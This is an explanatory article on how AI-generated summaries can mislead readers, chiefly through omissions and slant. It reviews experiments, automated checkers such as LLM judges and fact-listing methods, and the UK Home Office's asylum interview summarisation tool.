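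A misleading summary had a large effect in the video experiment but little effect here. One likely reason is that these participants had read the article only minutes before, while those in the video experiment had seen the clip at least a day before. These participants could also answer "unsure" if their memory was hazy, whereas those in the video experiment had to choose a sign. The inspector at the council meeting is closer to the video experiment in both respects, because the visit was weeks ago and a councillor who asks for the weight limit expects a number.

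The chatbot result matters for summaries because many products invite readers to ask questions about the summary. An earlier experiment at the MIT Media Lab, *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), suggests that false memories from a conversation can last. Two hundred people watched a video of a crime and then answered questions, five of them misleading. Those interviewed by a chatbot built on a language model formed over three times as many false memories as a control group, and 1.7 times as many as people who answered a survey. A week later, the number had not fallen. In both experiments the researchers had designed the chatbot to mislead, so neither shows how often an ordinary chatbot would mislead people by accident.

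### Opinions and purchases

A reader who never saw the source has no memory of it to check the summary against. Alessa and colleagues (2025) studied such readers using product reviews. They found that language models sometimes changed a review's sentiment when summarising it. About 84% of people said they would buy a product after reading a summary, compared with 52% after reading an original review.

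According to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*, one explanation the researchers offer is that models concentrate on the beginning of a text. If a customer's review starts with praise and ends with "but the battery died after a month", the summary could make the customer sound delighted.

This explanation is plausible, but the 32-point gap doesn't isolate the harm done by changed sentiment, because a summary is also shorter than a review, easier to read, and free of rambling and spelling mistakes, any of which might make a product more appealing. To measure the effect of sentiment alone, researchers would need to compare these summaries with equally short and smooth ones that keep the review's balance. The sample was also small, and people can say they would buy something without spending any money. The result justifies a larger experiment, but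 it shouldn't be taken as a forecast of sales.

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, ran a larger and better controlled experiment. In April 2025, they showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results on raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Of the 12 results on each page, four stressed benefits, four stressed harms and four were neutral. About four-fifths of the participants also saw a 100-word summary by GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms. The summary drew entirely on the 12 results, so the participants who saw it had no information that the others lacked.

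Participants then rated, on six-point scales, their attitude to the subject, how likely they were to use or consume it, and their support for a related policy. The table shows how far the summaries moved the average rating towards the position each summary supported, compared with the page that had no summary.

| | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Intended behaviour | 0.15 (not significant) | 0.35 |
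| Support for a policy | 0.06 (not significant) | 0.34 |

The first row is the most informative. The two versions of the summary moved attitudes in opposite directions by almost the same amount. If reading any summary made people warmer towards a subject, both would have moved attitudes in the same direction, so the slant was responsible. This result is cleaner than the one on product reviews, even though no group read a balanced summary.

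The effect was modest, at about 0.25 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread). The typical person who read about benefits had a more favourable attitude than roughly 60% of those who saw no summary. After reading about benefits, people who knew less about the subject changed their attitudes more. People who trusted AI more also tended to change their attitudes more. A summary at the top of the page changed attitudes more than one in the middle, but position had no significant effect on intentions or policy support.

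These shifts did not require invented facts. The summaries presented only one side, as a summary of the bridge report would if it left out the engineer's view. The researchers asked for one-sided summaries, and real search summaries are seldom so lopsided. Participants also couldn't click on the results and gave their opinions straight afterwards, so the experiment can't show whether the shifts would last a week or persist after a visit to one of the websites.

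Summaries can also mislead in the opposite direction, by making a lopsided argument look balanced. *First Impressions* (2026), which examines AI summaries shown beside product reviews, cites earlier research in which summaries of polarised online discussions led people to see the discussions as balanced.

### Learning from accurate summaries

People also learn from summaries, despite the hazards described so far. *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments from spring 2024 that tested this. In the first, 193 people read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919, either in an adapted blog post by experts or in a summary by GPT-4o. In the second, about 1,900 people read either shortened Wikipedia articles or AI summaries about the strike and about the student protests that led American universities to create departments of ethnic studies.

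In both experiments, people who had read the AI version answered more factual questions correctly. The difference was 0.48 standard deviations each time, nearly twice the shift in attitudes in the search experiment. Telling people that an AI had written the text did not reduce this benefit, which appeared at every level of income and education.

The first experiment favoured the AI, because the researchers gave GPT-4o the test questions and answers and told it to include that information. The second was fairer, because a reader of any of the texts could answer the questions, and the researchers still found the same advantage for the AI.

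The researchers compared short AI and human accounts of the same event, which they made about the same length, so the results don't show that people learn more from a summary than from the longer document behind it. They suspect that the AI versions did better because they were clearer, and the AI sentences did tend to be shorter than Wikipedia's. This benefit comes from how the summary is written, so an accurate summary by a clear human writer might offer it too.

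Errors played no part in that advantage, because the researchers made sure that the texts all contained the facts in the questions. But clear writing presumably helps people remember whatever it contains, so a summary that helps them remember the date of a strike may also help them remember a repair deadline that the model made up. Karell and colleagues did not test this, and they measured only what people could recall straight after reading.

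Some participants read summaries that GPT-4o had written from a conservative or a liberal point of view, and they also scored higher than readers of Wikipedia. Xu and colleagues found that a slant changes attitudes, so a one-sided summary could plausibly teach people facts while also shifting their opinions, and a test of factual knowledge would not detect the shift.

Such a test would also miss an omission, because it covers only facts that appear in every version. A councillor who read the clear summary without the weight limit could get full marks on the number of bridges, the corroded bearings and the cost of repairs, and outscore a colleague who had struggled through the whole report. That councillor could still send a 30-tonne lorry over Mill Lane bridge, unaware of the limit.

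## Source links and automatic checkers

A link beside "Mill Lane bridge may stay open" could take the councillor to that line in the inspector's report. The councillor will probably see the weight limit if it is in the next sentence, but the link won't help if the limit is three pages further on.

### What a link can show

To check a summary, a reader has to find the passage behind each sentence and compare the two. Links to the source passages remove the first step, which reduces *c*, the time a check takes, in the rule that a check is worthwhile when *p* × *d* × *L* > *c*. In the earlier example, a half-hour check that caught half of all serious errors was worthwhile only if more than 10% of summaries contained one. If links cut the check to three minutes and it still caught half of the errors, that threshold would fall to 1%.

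Links work well for catching contradictions, since a link on "80 tonnes" would lead to a source line where the figure is 18. They also help with lost hedges, provided the reader notices the "may" in the source sentence about the drain. An invented repair deadline has no supporting passage, so its link should be missing or lead somewhere irrelevant. But it might lead to the re-inspection date, which a hurried reader could mistake for support.

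Omitted material has no sentence in the summary to attach a link to. For someone who checks only by following links, *d* is therefore close to zero for omissions, even if the links make checking easier.

Park, Sather and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology*, describe a tool with this weakness. New patients often come to their Boston clinic with records from other hospitals, which staff compile into PDFs. The tool searches the PDFs for relevant passages and has GPT-4o summarise them, citing a file name and page number. In a pilot in September 2025, surgeons and physician assistants used it on 62 patients' charts and rated each summary from 1 to 5.

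| Quality | Rated 4 or 5 | Rated 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Citations present and appropriate | 85% | 15% |
| Accurate | 84% | 16% |
| Useful | 81% | 19% |
| Succinct | 79% | 21% |
| Thorough, without omissions | 55% | 45% |

The 45% includes ratings of 3, the midpoint of the scale, so not all of those summaries were bad. But the researchers grouped the other ratings the same way, and thoroughness still scored far lower.

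Staff reported errors in 25 of the 62 summaries, and two clinicians judged that 13 of the 25 had errors that could affect treatment. One summary put the cancer in the wrong breast, which a reader would see by opening a link to the scan report. Others left out findings in the opposite breast or didn't mention that a biopsy clip (a tiny marker that shows surgeons where a sample came from) had moved. Of the 17 summaries with errors about scans, 13 were missing information and four had incorrect information.

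The search step may explain some of the gaps, because the model could not summarise or cite a page that the search had not found, but Park and colleagues did not test this. They had also built the tool, and they counted only the errors that staff noticed and reported, so there may have been more. Checking also took time. One user said that "proofing" was a step they hadn't needed when writing their own summaries, and the median answer on whether the tool saved time was neutral.

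### Links that attract attention

Readers seldom open sources, so some designers try to make links harder to ignore. In *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 26 creative professionals developed climate stories with an AI assistant that quoted from research documents. One version of the assistant had numbered badges that opened the source document. The other also underlined each quotation in green, yellow or red to show how closely it matched the source, and clicking the quotation opened the document at the relevant passage.

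With the underlines, participants hovered over citations an average of 21.35 times in a 20-minute task, compared with 3.46 without them. The underlines accounted for 525 of the 555 hovers, and the plain version had no underlines, so these averages don't show a sixfold increase in checking. Hovers on the badges fell to about one per person. Participants trusted the system more with the underlines and opened a source 2.58 times on average, up from 1.77, but the difference in source openings was not statistically significant.

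The colours did direct attention to the right places. Participants hovered much more often over each red underline than over each green one. The researchers reviewed all 84 quotations marked yellow or red and found that 79 were wrong, but they did not review the 1,256 marked green. A perfect match shows that the words are in the source, but the summary may still have dropped the conditions attached to them.

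### Passages or explanations

A tool can also show readers the evidence, either by quoting the relevant passages or by having a model explain why a statement is right. In a March 2026 study, Irons, Cooper and colleagues at Australia's national science agency compared both methods with providing the full text. In the study, 162 Americans judged 15 AI-generated answers about three news articles on threatened animals. The researchers had made about 30% of the answers wrong by replacing correct ones with plausible false ones.

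One group had the full article. A second had the three paragraphs that shared the most distinctive words with the answer. A third had a language model's explanation but not the article.

| Evidence | Time per correct judgement | Judgements that were correct | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | 71.5% | 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | 64.7% | 81% |
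| Model's explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | 86.5% | 40% |

The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, but this is weak evidence in favor of the explanations. Someone who accepted every answer unread would have scored 70%, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of how many errors people caught.

The last column is a rough calculation from the published averages. If exactly 30% of answers are wrong and people accept a share *w* of those, then acceptance minus accuracy equals 0.6*w* − 0.3. For the group with explanations, *w* is about 60%, so they caught about 40% of the wrong answers. Irons and colleagues compared the groups directly and also found that people with explanations were significantly worse at spotting wrong answers than either of the other groups, and trusted the AI behind the answers more.

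The test was unfair to the explanations because the researchers prompted the model to justify every answer, including the false ones, although it sometimes explained why an answer was wrong instead. Participants, however, had been told that a different AI would check the answer. A model told to argue both sides might do less harm. Still, the result is a good reason to show readers the inspector's own words rather than a second model's opinion of them.

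When an answer was a list or a summary, people with the full article were the most accurate, although their lead over people with retrieved paragraphs was not statistically significant. The participants were members of the public judging short answers. Because the researchers excluded people who didn't look at the evidence, the results show only how well people check an answer once they open a source. The study also didn't test whether people notice that a summary has left something out.

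### How an LLM judge checks a summary

Instead of asking a reader to check, an organisation can use an LLM judge, usually in the following steps:

1. Software puts the source, the summary and an instruction into one prompt. The instruction may ask only whether the source supports everything in the summary, or also whether anything important is missing.
2. The judge model generates a verdict, such as "pass" or "fail", or a score from 0 to 10.
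3. The software may repeat the request several times and combine the results, since the same model can give different answers.
4. A fixed rule turns the result into a decision. For example, the software might flag every summary that scores 7 or less.
5. Someone reviews the flagged summaries, and the rest go through.

The detection rate is the share of faulty summaries that the judge flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good summaries that it flags. Both are needed to assess the judge, because one that flags every summary has a detection rate of 100%.

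In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, from August 2026, Fox and colleagues measured both rates for omissions in notes of medical consultations. To get notes with known omissions, they made 500 pairs. One note in each pair contained every fact on a checked list from the consultation, and the other differed by a single error. The error was a missing fact in 298 pairs, and an added false statement or an altered statement in the other 202.

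Removing a fact from the notes was difficult because about a third of the facts appeared more than once. Of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, only 71 passed the checks. The researchers kept some pairs in which part of the fact, or a full restatement of it, remained elsewhere.

They then tested eight judge designs, which were all the combinations of three choices: whether to ask about missing information, whether to request a verdict or a score, and whether to ask once or eight times. For each design they calculated paired discrimination:

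**Paired discrimination** = share of pairs in which the faulty note scores lower + half the share of ties

One checker design scored the note with the omission lower in 27% of pairs and gave both notes the same score in 63%. Counting each tie as half, its result was 0.27 + 0.315, or about 0.585, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

The eight designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content and between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. Four of the designs had no instruction to look for omissions, which makes the comparison slightly unfair, but the four that had one still scored only 0.54 to 0.63.

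Even those scores overstate how well the judges would work in practice, where there is no complete version of the same note for comparison. On single notes, the best design flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of complete ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Two of the pass-or-fail designs flagged 40% to 42% of notes with an omission, but also 32% of complete notes. The researchers reworded the prompts and had a program search for better ones, but neither approach produced a usable detector under the same settings.

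Those settings matter because the judges had to answer without reasoning first. When one design was allowed to reason, its paired discrimination on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.67 on a smaller set of pairs. A Gemini model with reasoning caught about 20% of notes with omissions at a low false-alarm rate. Better judges may therefore narrow the gap between detecting omissions and detecting false statements, but in these tests more reasoning improved both, so omissions remained much harder to detect. The physicians who reviewed drafts with planted errors showed no such gap, although their task was different.

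### Why a gap is hard to find

A probable cause lies in how language models read. For each token it processes, a model computes a list of numbers called a query and compares it with a similar list, called a key, for every token it can draw on. The better the match, the more that token contributes. Leaving out a scaling factor, the weight on token *j* is

exp(*q* · *kⱼ*) ÷ Σᵢ exp(*q* · *kᵢ*),

where *q* is the query and *kⱼ* the key of token *j*. This step is called attention. The words "80 tonnes" in a summary have keys, so the model can connect them with "18 tonnes" in the report. A missing weight limit has no tokens in the summary and therefore no key.

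Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) proposed this explanation in *AbsenceBench* after testing 14 models on a simple task. They deleted about 10% of the lines from poems, number sequences and changes to computer code, then showed each model both versions and asked which lines were missing. They scored the answers with F1, which rewards a model for finding missing lines and penalises it for listing lines that are still there. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average score, 71.2%.

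The researchers also gave three of the models the reverse task of finding inserted lines from *Harry Potter*. The models found nearly all of these in poems and scored at least 86.2% on code. Their scores on deletions were 56.9% lower on average. A short conventional program could have found every deleted line.

The researchers tested the explanation by putting a visible marker wherever they had deleted a line. Scores rose by an average of 35.7% across two kinds of marker. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 66.9% to 83.3% with a marker that read "missing line".

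This fits the idea that models need something to attend to, but it doesn't prove it, because the marker also makes the task easier by showing where to look. Fu and colleagues call their explanation an initial hypothesis. They tested models from 2025 or earlier, using documents that were identical to the originals except for the removed lines. A summary is harder to compare with its source because it rewords and shortens everything. Markers can't help there either, since anyone who knew where to put one would already have found the omission.

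### Listing the facts first

"Is anything missing?" gives a judge nothing to look for. "Does the summary give the 18-tonne limit?" does. Fox and colleagues found that detection improved when they replaced the first kind of question with many of the second. On the bridge report, their method would work like this:

1. A model lists the facts in the report without seeing the summary, so the summary can't influence the list.
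2. Another model removes duplicates and unsupported items, and grades how much each remaining fact matters.
3. A judge checks whether each fact is in the summary.
4. The software flags the summary if any critical fact is absent.

The table applies this to the councillor's first summary, using the councillor's priorities for the grades.

| Fact in the report | Grade | In the summary? |
|---|---|---|
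| The inspector examined four bridges | Peripheral | Yes |
| Three need no work | Peripheral | Yes |
| Mill Lane bridge has corroded bearings | Supporting | Yes |
| It may stay open | Critical | Yes |
| Only vehicles under 18 tonnes may use it | Critical | **No** |
| The council must re-inspect it by 1 March | Supporting | No |
| The inspector could not reach the north support | Supporting | No |
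| A blocked drain may be the cause | Peripheral | No |
| The council's engineer would close the bridge | Critical | **No** |
| Repairs would cost £240,000 | Peripheral | Yes |

The software would flag the summary and list the weight limit and the engineer's view as missing. It would not flag a summary that omitted only the north support, because that fact has a lower grade. In the study, extending the rule to supporting facts raised detection to 59.0% but also flagged 35.7% of complete notes.

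In one test, the rule about critical facts used in the last step caught 20.6% of the notes with an omission, while flagging notes with a low share of facts present caught 7.6%. Both methods used the same answers from the judge and allowed the same false-alarm rate. With about 38 facts per consultation, one missing fact hardly changes the share, which averaged 95.3% for complete notes and 92.9% for notes with an omission.

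The researchers also tested a cheaper version in which one model lists and checks the facts in response to a single prompt. The program that searched for better prompts had written this prompt earlier, but the prompt worked only once the model had room to reason. The software flags any note that scores below 10.

| | Separate steps | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
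| Complete notes flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Notes with a critical omission flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What the reviewer receives | The missing fact and its grade | A score |

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 notes have an omission. The separate steps would flag about 25 of them, along with 24 complete notes. The single prompt would flag 37, along with 56 complete notes. More worryingly, a pass from either method gives little reassurance, because the chance that a note contains an omission falls only from 10% before any check to about 8% after it passes the separate steps, or about 7% after it passes the single prompt.

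Both methods nearly always fail to flag a fact that has been dropped from its proper place but still appears elsewhere in the note. Of 57 such notes, the separate steps flagged none and the single prompt flagged four. The fact usually appeared under a different heading, so someone who looks only where it belongs would miss it. Checking each section separately might help, but the researchers have not tried it.

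The separate steps also miss false statements, because adding an invented repair deadline to a summary doesn't remove any facts from it. The single prompt did not have this problem. An organisation that used the separate steps would also need an ordinary judge to check for false statements.

These rates come from notes with one artificial error each. Both methods flagged a far larger share of 261 notes from commercial scribes. The separate steps flagged 51.7% of notes with a verified omission and 22.4% of those without one, while the single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively. The false-alarm rates are upper limits, because the audit that cleared those notes used a strict definition of error and may have missed real omissions. With a stricter threshold, the single prompt caught 32.2% of notes with omissions at a false-alarm rate of 5.2%. Anyone using it would have to set the threshold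 by testing it on their own documents.

Fox and colleagues, whose company sells evaluation tools, designed the method with separate steps. The method resembles the way they built the test, which could give it an advantage. They offer some evidence against this, including that a simpler fact-checking method with different prompts ranked the pairs about as well. They have also released the data and prompts. A physician on the research team compared ten conflicting verdicts without knowing which method had produced which, and agreed with the separate-step method every time.

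### Learning what matters from old summaries

A list of facts is useful only if there is a way to identify which ones matter. The method above does this using a model with a written guide. *OmitEHR*, from Stanford University in November 2026, learns from what clinicians included in their own summaries.

The researchers used 2.9 million sentences from the notes of 5,000 hospital admissions. GPT-5-mini judged whether the content of each sentence appeared in the clinician's summary of that stay. The researchers then trained a smaller model to predict these judgments from the notes alone. To check a new AI-written summary, the smaller model picks the 100 sentences it predicts a clinician would be most likely to use. An LLM judge looks for the content of each one in the summary, and the system reports any that are missing.

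The two clinicians judged 250 candidates from OmitEHR, ten from each of 25 summaries, and 250 from a system in which GPT-5-mini rated the importance of every sentence. They did not know which system had found each candidate.

| | OmitEHR | GPT-5-mini rates importance |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates that at least one clinician confirmed | 56.4% | 33.2% |
| Candidates that both confirmed | 28.4% | 6.8% |
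| Confirmed omissions per summary (at least one clinician) | 5.64 | 3.32 |

OmitEHR was also cheaper, at $0.03 to $0.13 per summary, and took less than 20 seconds. The judge checks at most 100 sentences, so its cost doesn't grow with the length of the record.

The 56.4% is the share of the system's warnings that were useful. Nobody read the full records to count the omissions it missed, so that number is unknown. An average record in the test set had about 600 sentences, more than 200 of which counted as important, so a list of 100 could not include every important sentence. Some of those sentences would have repeated each other, but a fact that appeared only once could be left off the list.

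A more basic problem is that a model trained on old summaries learns to treat whatever clinicians tend to leave out as unimportant. The training labels also agreed only moderately with two clinicians' judgements (kappa of 0.45 and 0.41), and all the records came from one medical centre. A council that receives one bridge report a year lacks the thousands of old summaries that a large hospital can use for training.

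### Changing the source

In COVERAGE-TRACE, also from November 2026, Karkehabadi and colleagues test whether a summary omits a fact by changing that fact in the source and measuring how much less likely the summary becomes. They don't ask a judge whether the fact is in the summary.

Suppose someone changes the limit in the bridge report from 18 tonnes to 12. To a language model reading the altered report, a summary that says "only vehicles under 18 tonnes" should now look less likely. A summary that doesn't mention a limit should look about as likely as before. The method never rewrites the summary. It uses the probabilities that a model assigns to the existing words:

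ℓ(*S* | *X*) = (1/*T*) Σ log p(*sₜ* | *X*, *s*₁ … *sₜ*₋₁)

Δ = ℓ(*S* | *X*) − ℓ(*S* | *X*′)

Here *S* is a summary of *T* tokens, *X* is the original source and *X*′ is the altered one. A large Δ suggests that the summary includes the fact, and a Δ near zero suggests an omission. The researchers average the result over up to three replacements so that it depends less on any one of them.

They tested this on 80 pairs of meeting summaries, where one summary in each pair contained a particular fact and the other did not. With four open models, the method had a 76% to 83% chance of ranking a random summary without the fact as more suspicious than a random one with it. Guessing would give 50%, and the best of the other methods they tried gave 64%. When they used replacements meant for a different example, the result fell to between 53% and 55%, so the method was responding to the right fact and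 not just to any change in the source.

It also responded to wording. When the researchers subtracted the effect of paraphrasing the source, the chance of a correct ranking fell to between 59% and 62%. In one case, replacing "simple" with "straightforward" reversed the result. A summary that paraphrases a fact could therefore appear to omit it.

The test was small, and 12 of the 80 pairs had construction faults, although excluding them hardly changed the main result. Many of the "omissions" were vaguer versions of a fact, such as "a large share" for "nearly three quarters", so the results may not apply to facts that are missing entirely. Two of the three researchers list an affiliation with the software company Intapp.

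The method also needs access to a model's word probabilities, which many commercial products don't provide. Someone also has to choose the fact to change, and a councillor who knew to test for the weight limit could look for it in the summary instead. COVERAGE-TRACE would make more sense as a second check on a list of facts drawn up by another program, though both would miss anything left off that list.

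## Human review in practice: summaries of UK asylum interviews

An organisation can also rely on a trained person who has both the summary and the source, instead of automatic checkers. The Home Office, the British interior ministry, does this for its Asylum Case Summarisation tool, which summarises interviews with people seeking asylum. Its caseworkers decide asylum claims for a living and, according to ministers, must read the source, so in principle they are much better placed than the councillor to catch errors.

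In the interview, a claimant describes what they fled and why they fear going back. The transcript can run to 50 pages or more. A caseworker, who may not have conducted the interview, then decides whether the fear is well founded.

Suppose a claimant says on page 31 that the police came to her family's house looking for her after she left the country. The visit is directly relevant to whether she would be in danger if she returned. A summary that covered her arrest and escape but omitted the visit would still read as a coherent account.

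The Home Office has said publicly only that the tool uses a large language model. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, the result of a six-month investigation by the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, identifies the model as GPT-4o. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) identifies it as GPT-4, a model from 2023. The Home Office has refused to release the prompt, so outsiders can't tell which facts the model is instructed to keep.

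### The 2024 pilot

The department tried the tool in two eight-week phases, the first in May and June 2024 and the second in September and October. According to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), 60 caseworkers had the tool in the first phase and 45 in the second, while 15 others worked without it in each phase. Those with the tool logged 334 cases and those without it logged 95.

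Technical specialists read every summary before a caseworker could use it. They withdrew 9% for being inaccurate or missing information, and caseworkers handled those cases in the usual way.

On average, caseworkers with the tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster, a saving of 32%. That implies about 72 minutes without the tool (23 ÷ 0.32) and 49 with it. Caseworkers logged the times themselves.

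In a survey of 26 users, 77% felt the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% felt it gave them the right amount of information, and 23%, probably six people, were not fully confident in it.

The designers left references to the transcript out of the summaries to keep the pilot technically simple. Some caseworkers said that without them the summaries saved little time. References would still not have revealed that the summary had left out the police visit.

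Reviewers also scored a sample of decisions and upheld a similar proportion from each group. The Home Office's conclusion that the tool "did not impact on decision quality" is too strong, for two reasons.

Specialists had already removed the summaries they judged faulty, so the comparison shows little about what happens when a caseworker receives a faulty summary. The comparison also covered few cases. *An inspection of asylum casework*, by the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration (Tuckett, 2026), reports that 51% of routinely sampled decisions were satisfactory in the year to March 2025. With a similar pass rate in the pilot, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would have been about 11 percentage points even if reviewers had scored all 429 cases. They scored only a sample, and the evaluation doesn't give its size.

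The department did describe the pilots as small-scale and recommend a full evaluation after deployment.

### Checks since the rollout

The Home Office began giving the tool to all asylum caseworkers in April 2026. It has not published an evaluation of the rollout, but it has released some results in response to information requests. In *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, an article in the newsletter Slow AI, Illingworth (2026) reports that specialists had checked 203 summaries, of which 139 passed and 45 failed. The remaining 19 are in neither group.

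Summaries that fail the first review, or that a reviewer flags, go to a second. Of the 56 that had been reviewed a second time, 30 failed, which is 15% of the original 203, compared with 22% at the first review. If the other 19 were all flagged, 64 summaries needed a second review and eight had not yet had one, so the 15% could rise to about 19%.

The campaigners call both rates "significantly higher" than the pilot's 9%, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. Both rates are higher, but the two sets of checks also differed in other ways.

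| | Pilot, 2024 | After rollout, April to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | All | 203 |
| Reasons for failure | Inaccurate, or missing information | Not useful for orientation, or factually inconsistent |
| Failure rate | 9% | 22% at first review, 15% after second |

Illingworth quotes the current rule from a Home Office reply of September 2026. A summary fails if specialists consider it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or give it 2 or below for consistency (factual agreement with the interview). Reviewers also score relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score cannot by itself make a summary fail.

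Under this rule, the summary without the police visit could pass, because everything in it agrees with the transcript and it would give a caseworker a fair idea of the case. A reviewer might still decide that the summary was not useful because of the gap, so some omissions probably do lead to failures. But the share of summaries that leave out something important could be much higher than 22%.

The rule makes sense if caseworkers read the whole transcript, because they will find the police visit there and the summary only has to orient them. If they don't read it all, the checks are least strict about the errors that caseworkers are least likely to discover.

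The change in criteria could raise or lower the failure rate. Missing information was enough to fail a summary in the pilot but reportedly isn't now, which should lower the rate. A summary can now also fail for being unhelpful even if it is accurate and complete, which should raise it. The reviewers, the cases and perhaps the prompt have changed as well. These figures therefore don't establish that the tool does worse in general use than it did in the pilot, though that is a reasonable worry.

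Critics also point out how few summaries the specialists checked. Open Rights Group puts the share at 0.3%, based on an estimated 70,000 cases over four months. The true share could be several times higher, because the department may handle a case without summarising a new interview.

The share of summaries reviewed hardly affects the accuracy of the estimated failure rate. If the specialists chose the 203 at random, the margin of error on the 22% is about six percentage points whether the total was 7,000 or 70,000. If they chose difficult or easy cases, a larger sample chosen the same way would be just as biased. The department has not disclosed enough to establish how the sample was chosen.

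In the pilot, a specialist read every summary before a caseworker relied on it. Nearly all summaries now reach caseworkers without that check, so claimants have largely lost the safeguard that produced the pilot's reassuring results.

Caseworkers can report a bad summary to an email inbox, which received seven reports in four months. If the tool had produced only 5,000 summaries in that time and 15% were faulty, there would have been 750 to report. Illingworth attributes the low number to people seldom using voluntary reporting channels, rather than to the quality of the summaries. That seems right, since a busy caseworker who spots a mistake may ignore the summary and carry on. But the seven reports are no evidence that caseworkers are catching most of the errors.

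### Do caseworkers still read the transcript?

Ministers defend the tool by pointing to what caseworkers must do. Alex Norris, then the asylum minister, told Parliament in April 2026 that nobody can use it to decide a claim, according to *Asylum* (2026) on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary exchanges. In a related answer on the same site, the department states that caseworkers must read all the evidence specific to a claimant before deciding. Its quality reviewers also check whether caseworkers considered every document.

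Caseworkers who follow that rule will reach the fact on page 31 even if the summary omits it. Automation bias could still affect how much weight they give it.

Illingworth sees a conflict between this rule and the time saved. The 23 minutes would otherwise be spent reviewing transcripts, so in Illingworth's view the saving exists only "to the extent that the summary replaces the record".

This is a good argument, but it goes a little too far. People who already know the outline of a story can read it faster without skipping anything. Forty-nine minutes is nearly a minute a page for a 50-page transcript, and many transcripts are presumably shorter. Some caseworkers will also have conducted the interview. In Tuckett's survey of 252 decision makers, 73% said their unit always or often used an "interview-decide" model, in which the interviewer presumably also decides the claim. For caseworkers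 who did the interview, a summary may replace part of a second reading, although it could distort what they remember.

An average of 49 minutes doesn't show that everyone read the transcript, however. Caseworkers could have spent about 49 minutes on every case, but they could equally have spent the full 72 minutes on two-thirds of their cases and three minutes on the rest. Ministers would be right about the rule either way, but in the second situation, claimants in a third of cases would depend almost entirely on the summary.

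The pilot's other evidence does little to settle this. None of the 11 caseworkers interviewed after the second phase felt that the summary had influenced their decisions, but people are poor judges of what influences them, and these caseworkers knew they were in a trial.

The routine quality check is also limited. A reviewer can see which facts a decision letter mentions, but if the letter omits the police visit, the reviewer can't tell from it whether the caseworker read about the visit and thought it unimportant or never reached page 31. The check also doesn't cover the summary itself. By the time of the inspection, the target for routine sampling was 2% of decisions.

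Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing from Open Rights Group and SOAS University of London, add that caseworkers do not have to check the summary against the transcript. This is compatible with the ministers' rule, because a caseworker can read the transcript without comparing it line by line with the summary. They might read all 50 pages, form an impression shaped by the summary, and never notice that a date differs between the two.

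Working conditions make careful reading less likely. In the inspector's survey, 84% of decision makers said that senior managers prioritised the quantity of their output, and only 2% said quality. Decision makers typically left after about 11 months. Skipping part of a transcript helps a caseworker meet a target, but it harms the claimant if the skipped part mattered.

Tuckett's findings describe the job rather than the summariser. Inspectors gathered their evidence between June and December 2025, before the rollout, and only six of the 252 respondents had used the summariser. His finding that "effectiveness and reliability were varied" was about a separate tool that searches policy on claimants' countries, although news coverage can make it seem to apply to both tools.

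National figures don't settle the dispute either. According to the Electronic Immigration Network, Open Rights Group calculated that monthly initial decisions since April 2026 were about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average time from interview to decision had risen by 29%. These figures don't show the promised efficiency, but they don't show that the tool slowed anyone down. Bot Mutiny reports that the number of people waiting for an initial decision halved in the year to June, which left fewer claims to decide. Staff turnover and changes in the mix of cases could also have affected the figures.

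The Home Office could collect better evidence fairly easily. It could log how long caseworkers keep each transcript open and how far they scroll. It could also run a study on closed cases, giving caseworkers a transcript and a summary with one important fact removed, then counting how many mention that fact in a practice decision. A comparison group given only the transcript would show how many miss the fact even without a summary. The study would test the safeguard directly without putting any claimant at risk.

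### The claimant as a checker

The claimant would know at once that the police visit was missing from the summary, because she remembers what happened to her family and doesn't have to search a 50-page transcript for it.

Claimants can correct the record of their interview, but at present they don't see the summary, so they can't point out its errors. According to Illingworth, Anna Turley, who succeeded Norris as minister, wrote in August 2026 that claimants "are not specifically told" that AI has played a part in their case.

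Showing claimants the summary would make omissions much easier to find. If a claimant writes that the summary leaves out the police visit on page 31, the caseworker only has to check that page.

Asking claimants to check their summaries would have drawbacks. Many would need a translation, and some would not know which facts matter in law, so they might correct the spelling of a village but overlook a more important error. Others might add to their account. The caseworker could usually identify these additions by checking the transcript, though the new facts may still be relevant to the claim. Waiting for replies would also take time, which the department adopted the tool to save.

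Without that opportunity, a claimant may not learn of a problem until the decision arrives. If a refusal letter doesn't mention the police visit, she can't tell whether the caseworker dismissed it or never read about it. She can usually appeal to a tribunal and tell the judge about the visit, but that would take much longer than a correction before the decision. Appeals were taking nearly 50 weeks on average in April 2025, according to the Electronic Immigration Network.

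### The legal opinion and a possible inspection

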